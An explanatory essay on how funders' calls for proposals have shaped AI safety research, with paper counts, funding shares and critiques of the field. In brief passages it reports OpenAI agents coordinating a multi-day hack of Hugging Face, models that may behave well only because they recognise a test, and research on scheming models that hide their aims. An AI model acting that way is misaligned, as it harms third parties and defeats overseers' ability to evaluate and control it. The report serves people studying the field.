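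The first round produced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, according to NSF. Most concern robots, vehicles, power grids or systems that learn by trial and error. A Harvard project is about generative AI such as ChatGPT, and one led by UCLA is about AI that generates sequences. None of the 11 summaries mentions inspecting and reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models, which the call had suggested safety might require. The most likely explanation is that the demand for rigorous guarantees suited control engineers. They already had methods for proving that a machine stays within limits, while nobody has comparable methods for a large language model.

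In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, announced $10 million in "fast grants" for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for separate fellowships.

### Open Philanthropy's 21 areas

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) is much more detailed than the funder's 2021 call. It lists 21 research areas in five groups. Seven are about making the inner workings of models easier to understand, five are about stress-testing models and hardening them, and five are about subtle misbehaviour such as deceiving evaluators. Two are about theoretical grounds for trusting a system. The last two are clearer thinking about the risks and entirely new approaches to controlling AI far more capable than people.

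Open Philanthropy starred eight areas as its favourites, four of them in the stress-testing group. It marked three others with a dagger, meaning that proposals would have to meet a high standard. It encouraged anyone considering several areas to avoid those three.

Staff drew up the list with help from technical advisers and admitted that it was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant to identify the most important research. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for trainees who might join the funder's team, whoever writes such a call spends a long time reviewing the literature on a topic and gathers opinions from many outside people.

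A new colleague can change what a funder asks for. Jake Mendel, who had worked on interpretability, joined the team some months before the call closed. In a comment on Mendel's essay *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), another grantmaker thinks that the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel. The group on understanding models was the largest in the 2025 call, but Mendel's arrival cannot explain why interpretability was included, because it had also been one of the four directions in 2021.

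Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy planned to reply within two weeks and invite promising applicants to send a full proposal. In the first posted version of its call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy hoped to decide within about two months of the application, but it later changed this to two months from the full proposal. Grants would usually be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for anything from computing to a new research institute, whereas the 2015 competition had refused to buy computing facilities.

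A 300-word form makes it easy for newcomers to apply, and Open Philanthropy wanted people who had "barely thought about" the topics. The form also makes it easy to relabel existing work, since an applicant needs only a paragraph or two connecting that work to a starred area. Open Philanthropy's main chances to notice relabelling were the full proposal and, for small grants, a short video call.

Open Philanthropy gave priority to proposals within the 21 areas but expected to fund some work outside them. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* describes a separate call for policy research, which covered six subjects, including law, company policy and international governance. The *Request for proposals* for that call has a section on ineligible subjects. A third call covered tests of what AI systems can do.

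### What followed the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025. They came to $157 million, compared with $46 million the year before. The chief executive gives the call part of the credit. But Mendel points out that the technical team tripled in size over roughly the same period, and that its grants about tripled too. Both explanations are plausible, because a funder needs staff to review the extra applications. The $157 million also includes grants made outside the call.

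Mendel spends most of the time trying to get better proposals rather than choosing between those that arrive. For example, the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged a more ambitious plan and, after several conversations, gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. The grant shows how a funder can change what researchers do, but Mendel described it in a post recruiting grantmakers and presumably chose a case that had gone well.

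Since then Coefficient Giving has relied more on approaching people directly. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed in January 2026, and it moved some of the staff time to finding gaps itself. Its overall giving has meanwhile grown quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments for technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. They were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone.

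Some of the new grants are much larger than the 2025 call. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on all 21 areas of that call. Redwood Research, an established laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, received an initial $10 million for an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

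Warren Weaver worked in much the same way at the Rockefeller Foundation. The method is fast and can produce organisations that nobody would have proposed in 300 words, but a lot depends on whom the grantmakers know. In a letter, the chief executive warns of the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors".

### The Alignment Project

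The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from its own funds and from partners in several countries. The total had reached £27 million by the time AISI announced the first awards. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and 60 of them won funding. About one in 13 applicants succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015.

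The winners come from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. AISI judged the first applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results. These broad criteria left room for researchers from disciplines where a list of 21 technical areas might have put people off.

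Some of the money comes from companies whose products the research is about. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. This raises the same question about independence as the Human Genome Project's ethics programme, whose grantees depended on the body they studied. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and having more than a dozen backers should make it easier to resist pressure from any one of them.

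Schmidt Sciences, the charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also supports the Alignment Project. It ran a call for proposals named SAFE-AI, which Open Philanthropy listed among the alternatives for people seeking funding in 2025.

### Different boundaries in 2026

The calls of 2026 define the subject by who leads the work, where it happens or which models it uses. Humanity AI, an initiative of ten American charities, offers $10 million in its *Open Call for Proposals* for projects led by the people whom AI affects, such as workers, teachers, students and artists. It will not fund projects that mainly teach people to use AI, spread particular AI tools, or do research without community action. Much of the technical work that Open Philanthropy wanted would therefore be ineligible. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), by contrast, excludes education and advocacy.

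Astralis Foundation has set aside about $10 million under its call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada. Astralis argues that the United States and China will almost certainly build the most powerful systems, but that other countries have influence through chip supplies, money, talent and diplomacy. It wants projects that build this influence, use it to make AI safer, or help the two powers cooperate. Astralis also lists what it will not fund, but its choice of subject already excludes most technical safety research.

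Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's service for training existing models further. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive such modification, but the company calls its list "non-exhaustive on purpose".

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* is a response to the concentration of computing, talent and power in a few places. Foresight invites projects on community-owned computers, cooperation between people and AI systems, and science in which AI does most of the work. Applicants should want to work in person at its offices in San Francisco or Berlin, and it considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. This favours people who can get to those two cities, even though the call promotes decentralised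 AI.

| Funder | Year | Sum | Topics invited | Excluded or discouraged | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $16.6 million awarded | Four directions on large neural networks | Work outside the four directions | Anyone |
| NSF | 2023 | $20 million | Learning systems with strong evidence of safety | Safety as a by-product of performance; defence against adversaries | US universities and non-profits |
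| Open Philanthropy | 2025 | About $40 million planned | 21 technical areas | High bar for three of the areas | Experts and newcomers |
| AISI | 2025 | £27 million | Alignment, from many disciplines | Work with little relevance to alignment | Applicants worldwide |
| Humanity AI | 2026 | $10 million | Community-led work on education, jobs and culture | AI literacy, AI adoption, research alone | US charities, and individuals whom one sponsors |
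| Astralis Foundation | 2026 | About $10 million | Middle powers' part in making AI safe | Work unrelated to middle powers | Researchers, writers, builders and conveners |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | Safety of open-weight models | Work on closed models | People whose safety projects could use the credits |
| Foresight Institute | 2026 | Usually $30,000 to $100,000 per grant | Local computing, coordination, AI-led science | Requests for money alone | Individuals, teams and organisations |

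### Reasons for the exclusions, and the case against them

Funders who exclude work on making AI more capable do so mainly because companies already pay for it and because faster progress could bring the dangers sooner. NSF's rule is as hard to apply as the similar one in the 2015 competition. It would probably exclude a proposal to make a self-driving car recognise pedestrians more accurately, even though the work would make the car safer. By contrast, Open Philanthropy was especially interested, in its 2021 call, in using better feedback to train models for tasks that would otherwise be difficult, which is close to a definition of making them more capable.

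The Future of Life Institute, which now funds doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, defines "AI existential safety" research by its purpose. The research must analyse how AI might cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, or be able to help make that risk extremely low. The same experiment can therefore qualify or not depending on the plan behind it. This seems right in principle, since a method for understanding models can have many uses. But the plan is the easiest part of a proposal to tailor to a funder, so reviewers have to know the subject well enough to tell whether the work is really connected to existential safety.

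Funders also often refuse work because somebody else will pay for it. Foresight Institute accepts that other topics matter but focuses on those it considers "largely neglected". In one of its 21 areas, Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to the most widely studied method. Choosing neglected topics is sensible for a small funder, because an extra $50,000 makes little difference to a crowded one. But neglect alone is a poor guide. Researchers may have avoided a topic because it is unpromising, and a crowded topic may still lack the dull comparative studies that would show which methods work, as happened in explainable AI. Funders can also be wrong about what others are paying for, especially when budgets change as fast as they did in 2026.

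NSF did not explain why it excluded defence against adversaries. It has long funded cybersecurity research separately and may have wanted to avoid paying twice. The exclusion is hard to apply to AI, because the weakness that lets an attacker mislead a system may also make it fail by accident. One project NSF funded, at the University of Virginia, generates "adversarial scenarios" to test self-driving software. It presumably qualified because the scenarios are rare traffic situations rather than attacks on the car.

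The daggers in the 2025 call are harder to defend on the funder's own reasoning. Open Philanthropy wrote that many current techniques would probably fail once AI became capable enough, and that it was far from confident any existing one would keep working. Yet it marked new approaches to this problem with a dagger. One commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* was more excited about these "moonshots" than about some of the mainstream work, but later conceded being at least partly wrong in the wider argument.

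The best defence is that speculative proposals are very hard to judge. A funder that cannot tell a deep idea from a confused one may waste money and encourage more confused ones. Mendel says that when the team neglects something, it is often because it lacks the time or expertise to sort good proposals from bad. A critic replying to Mendel's post partly agrees, but thinks the funder is able to support research on the hardest parts of the problem and mostly doesn't because few of its grantmakers understand that research. The critic had suggested about ten people who could help, many of whom did not want to give up their research but would distribute money part-time.

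If a funder sets a high bar for an area because few people have the expertise to evaluate it, the bar can prolong that shortage, since few people enter an area that a major funder discourages. The Alignment Project and the grant to Tsimerman are some evidence that funders are trying to address this by bringing in mathematicians and economists. It is too early to know what the research will produce.

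The Cooperative AI Foundation has chosen to fund research, and Humanity AI to fund action. One reason for a research funder to exclude campaigns is that its reviewers are unlikely to be good at judging both research and campaigns. Humanity AI favors action because it thinks the people affected by AI should set the agenda, and that a study leaves them no better off if it leads to no action. But campaigners need facts too, and a group that wants to challenge surveillance at work may first have to find out how the software behaves. Humanity AI partly allows for this by funding audits, tests and datasets that serve the community's aims.

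Funders also favour open models for their own reasons. Humanity AI gives priority to open models because it wants AI that communities can control. Thinking Machines has released open-weight models, so it benefits directly from research on making such models safer, and the credits introduce researchers to its product. Outsiders can repeat experiments on an open model, which they often cannot do on a closed one. The drawback is that a problem that appears only in a company's closed model would go unstudied.

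### Shared advisers and shared money

Many of these calls share people and money. Open Philanthropy helped fund NSF's programme. Macroscopic Ventures, an investor and donor, partnered with Astralis on the call on middle powers and is one of three funders of Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on whether AI systems could be conscious. Eric Schmidt took part in OpenAI's fast grants, and his charity backs the Alignment Project. Bengio advises Astralis and founded one of the Alignment Project's grantees. Ganguli received funding from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and later from the Alignment Project. If applicants agree, Foresight Institute may pass their proposals to another funder, Lightcone Commons. *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists what each funder gives, warns that it may count some money twice because funders also give to each other.

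The post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, but that most of this money depends on a "tiny number" of advisers. It is a recruiting appeal by someone at Coefficient Giving, who had a reason to stress the shortage. But Mendel's figures also suggest a shortage, since only three people were investigating technical grants when the team expected to give away more than $140 million in a year.

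Funders can also come to think alike by reading the same things. To support its forecast of when AI will be able to automate AI research, Astralis cites writers at Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient Giving until 2025. It also cites a Coefficient Giving report in its account of rapid economic growth. If the automation forecast is wrong, several funders may be making the same mistake.

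It is much less clear that the overlap has made the calls alike. Some topics recur, such as systems that learn to cheat their evaluators, which appear in Open Philanthropy's calls of 2021 and 2025 and in the one from Thinking Machines. But researchers were writing widely about this problem, so the funders could have picked it up independently. Funders with close ties also differ clearly. NSF excluded defence against adversaries from a programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, while half of Open Philanthropy's starred areas in 2025 involved simulated attacks on AI systems. Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic support calls on subjects as far apart as AI consciousness and the influence of middle powers, and Longview's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* covers another.

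Researchers could test whether shared advisers make calls more alike by using the measure that Myers used to compare scientists' papers with NIH's calls. If calls that shared advisers were more similar than other calls from the same year on the same broad subject, the advisers would be a likely reason. The calls are public, but most of the lists of advisers are not. Astralis names six of its advisers, whereas Open Philanthropy's 2025 call refers only to "our technical advisors".

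## Has AI safety matured as a field?

AI safety has most of the outward signs of an established field. Several large funders support it, its training programmes reject most applicants, its papers appear at the main machine-learning conferences, and AI companies act on the results of its tests. But it has no agreed standards and has never had to operate without its largest funder. How much it has grown depends on which work is counted as safety.

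### Counting papers and people

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the widest count. ETO, which tracks research on new technologies, trained a machine-learning model to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security.

Three newer counts cover only conference papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort abstracts from ten conferences, and counted work as safety only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* applies a similar definition to three leading machine-learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from keywords, and their definition of safety also includes robustness and explainability.

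| Count | Safety papers | Share of all papers covered |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | About 45,000, 2018–2023 | About 2% of AI research |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,874 at twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2.8% |
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 3.1% (6.4% in 2025) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2,328 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 4.2% (6.1% in 2025, 8.3% in 2026) |

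Some philosophers would draw the boundary much wider. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The choice of definition greatly affects the growth rate. On Silva and Oduro's narrow definition, safety barely existed at conferences before 2023, but its share of conference papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, a 13-fold increase. If we include the papers they class as AI ethics, on subjects such as discrimination and privacy, the field was already well established in 2020, and its share has since more than doubled, from 5% to 12%.

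Counts of people vary just as much. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers were all on the safety side, but only 1,233 had written more than one. Staff lists from 2025 suggest that even fewer people work on safety full-time, with about 600 technical researchers at dedicated organisations and teams and about 500 people in policy and other non-technical work.

### Who pays

The gifts listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, updated on 1 November 2026, add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total.

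The drop is less certain than it looks. The bulletin credits the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, with $250 million for 2026, but the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the bulletin lists as a separate funder, is also not fully independent of Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the fund's 2026 main round.

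Nobody seems to publish a comparable total for governments or companies, so their shares are unknown. Britain put £100 million into an AI taskforce in 2023, as Lazar and Nelson (2023) note in *AI safety on whose terms?* The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years. A fund backed by several AI companies is much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees sharing just over $5 million, and the bulletin reports that the fund appears to be winding down. The companies' biggest contribution is probably the salaries of their own safety teams. These aren't public, but counting them would lower Coefficient Giving's share of all spending.

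The field has survived the loss of one large donor. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many AI safety projects in 2022 and closed when the exchange went bankrupt that year. Ahmed and colleagues, who are critical of the community, still found it "going strong" in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024).

Losing Coefficient Giving would be a harder test. The other funders expect to give about $850 million in 2026, or $600 million without the OpenAI Foundation. If they do, they will give more than all the listed funders gave in 2025. But some organisations would be in trouble. Besides its large grants to Redwood Research and Resolution, Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. FAR.AI, a research group, is better protected. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder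 Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, though Coefficient Giving is one.

### Training, jobs and places to publish

The field has plenty of young researchers. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer is a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.) MATS also led 48 papers in the three-conference count, more than any other organisation. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, had made 1,276 small grants by November 2026, nearly all that year.

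More than 2,000 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and the field is short of senior researchers to supervise them. Firearm research had a different problem. Newcomers kept arriving when funding was scarce, but few of them went on to train successors. It is too early to know whether more of AI safety's recruits will do so, because most of them are so new.

University posts are harder to count. Using a broad definition, ETO's *AI safety* counts 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon University and 588 from Tsinghua University from 2019 to 2024, but these counts do not show how many professors regard safety as their subject. Higher pay elsewhere also draws people away from universities. Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

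Silva and Oduro found that 97% of AI safety papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing venues rather than at dedicated safety venues. Much of the remaining work appears on preprint servers or LessWrong, an online forum. ETO's analysts had to write their own definition for *How we define AI safety tools* because they found no authoritative journal, no single category in the main research repositories and no accepted rule for what belongs. About 94% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied use automated metrics, but researchers have no common measure of success, as speech recognition had with word error rate.

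### Companies use the tests, but the problem remains

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI evidently takes the results of these tests seriously, since it held back a product at its own expense.

Companies also give outside groups access to their work. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Two of these four groups trace back to winners of the 2015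 competition, Transluce to Jacob Steinhardt and METR to Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center started it. This is probably the best evidence that early grants helped produce something people outside the field now use, although neither organisation was part of the 2015 projects.

Researchers still don't know how to make advanced AI safe. OpenAI's tests caught a model that its training had failed to make acceptable. Coefficient Giving also mentions that OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack, lasting several days, of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood Research's chief scientist helped with an independent investigation of the hack. The field can now supply experts to investigate failures and tests that sometimes prevent a bad release, but it has no method that reliably stops such behaviour. Passing a test is also limited reassurance, since a model may behave well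 because it recognises the test.

### Thinly studied areas

There seems to be no recent survey of what experts most want studied. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, but its last interview was in February 2024, before about nine-tenths of the papers in the three-conference count came out. Funders' calls for proposals are a rough substitute, since funders consult experts when they write them.

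Published work is concentrated in a few areas. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as intended) make up 72% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. More than one source suggests that little work has been done in three other areas.

**AI systems in use.** Only 0.8% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied draw on deployed systems, and 0.4% audit one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) likewise finds that AI companies have given low priority to risks that appear after deployment. Safety and reliability still made up a larger share of the companies' papers on generative AI (20%) than of universities' (14%).

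Company interests probably explain a good part of this gap. The companies hold the records of how people use their models. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. Lack of interest among safety researchers is a weaker explanation. Even in AI ethics, which focuses on present harms, only about 5% of papers in Silva and Oduro's data use evidence from deployed systems, so access seems to be a problem for everybody.

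**Control, scheming and dangerous capabilities.** Control means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is working against its operators, and scheming means a model hides its aims. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk combined. The three-conference count, which runs into 2026, includes 101 such papers, or 4% of its total. Funders most often cite these dangers as their reason for supporting the field.

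Open Philanthropy's 2025 call invited work on subtle misbehaviour, and Redwood Research, a pioneer of AI control, has a large grant from Coefficient Giving, so a lack of calls can't be the cause. Much of the research exists but never reaches a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. Some findings about biological weapons may also be too dangerous to publish.

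So AI safety lacks outside scrutiny more than it lacks effort. That could still do harm. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that work on scheming is repeating the mistakes of the hopeful experimenters who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago and read too much into what they saw.

Silva and Oduro counted 19 papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns how AI systems behave when they deal with each other. The three-conference count includes 45. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, with data up to March 2025, also found hardly any company research on the safety of agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, most likely because there were few such systems to study until recently. In response, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three partners offered up to $10 million for multi-agent safety in a call that closed in August 2026. They had announced no winners by 1 November,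 so any effect on publications should appear from 2027.

A shortage of staff at funders might explain why these areas are thinner than others, which a general shortage of people doesn't. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new recruit at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. When so few people direct so much money, they can easily miss a topic that none of them knows well.

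The main donor's own limits matter too. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, staff write that they can typically offer other donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next grant, partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to support some areas and organisations. The figure may be generous because the piece is an appeal for donations, but staff still openly acknowledge that good projects go unfunded for reasons unrelated to their quality.

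### A closed circle?

Ahmed and colleagues argue that an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, sustains AI safety. They say this community grew out of effective altruism and related movements, and that it maintains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions, which support one another.

Their argument is most serious as a point about evidence. If the same group forecasts the danger, recruits students who find the forecast convincing, funds their research and judges the results, its members might agree because of how they were selected, even if nobody was dishonest and no funder pressured anyone.

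Roytburg and Miller provide some support for the view that AI safety has matured as a field. In their co-authorship network, 83% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics, and 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two. They checked these figures against randomised networks, so chance does not explain them. But they did not compare them with figures for other pairs of neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and language processing, so 83% may be typical.

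Transformer describes funders and researchers who share offices, friends and sometimes homes. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, blaming the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Hendrycks is part of this community, so it evidently tolerates some dissent. Coefficient Giving does too, since it funds a site that publishes such criticism.

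Researchers reply that they work this way because AI moves too fast for ordinary peer review, which is in poor shape anyway, with overworked reviewers now using chatbots to review papers. That is a fair reason to post results early, but not to avoid review by strangers altogether. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at conferences, they usually gave weaker reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

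The field's growth is a better answer to Ahmed and colleagues. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. Most safety papers now come from researchers outside the circle, although they may have taken their questions from it.

### Whose safety?

Lazar and Nelson argue that the prevailing technical agenda in AI safety cannot answer critical questions about AI, and that only a "sociotechnical approach", which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it, can limit its dangers. They also point out that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Their argument covers future dangers as well as present ones. For example, whether a model helps someone build a weapon depends on who can use it and who monitors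 its use, as well as on what information the model can provide.

Several papers in Silva and Oduro's data found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. These findings are awkward for the technical agenda because faults in safety measures should matter to safety researchers however safety is defined, yet the papers presented them as ethics issues. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

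Silva and Oduro also report that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. This is weaker evidence, because their sorting rules assigned most work on social bias in language models to the ethics category.

Some people reject the wider meaning outright. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana called it "totally absurd" to confuse existential risk with who appears in generated pictures. A more careful objection is that fields need boundaries. AI ethics has its own conferences and nearly twice as many papers in Silva and Oduro's data, and a funder that counted every harm as safety would still have to decide which harms to fund first. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* takes a middle position, finding a lot of overlap between what the two camps want and proposing topics that treat AI systems as parts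 of larger social systems.

Lazar and Nelson seem right that tests of a model alone cannot establish that it will be safe in use. That doesn't mean one field has to study every harm, but someone has to study the harms that safety measures cause.

### How much of the growth came from calls

Calls directly paid for only a small share of the new papers. Between 2019 and 2026, the yearly number of safety papers at the three conferences rose by about 945, counting only papers with full text available. About 145 of these (15%) were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, and that figure includes papers from company researchers and training fellowships as well as grant-funded work.

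Across all eight years, authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, about 5% of the total, and the Future of Life Institute in eight. Only some of that money came through calls. The search missed some acknowledgements and may have missed government programmes, but calls still probably funded well under a tenth of the papers directly, and researchers would have written some of the funded papers anyway.

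The rise of AI itself explains much more. Research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT made such models famous and before Open Philanthropy's $40 million call. The narrow definitions add to the effect because they count only work on highly capable systems, and there were few such systems to study in 2019.

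Calls for proposals may have had more influence than papers' acknowledgements show. Most winners of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call worked at universities, where they could train students and interest colleagues who never received a grant. Researchers could test this by checking how many of the 804 papers from 2026 with no known link to a safety organisation or funder have an author who once studied or published with a grant winner.
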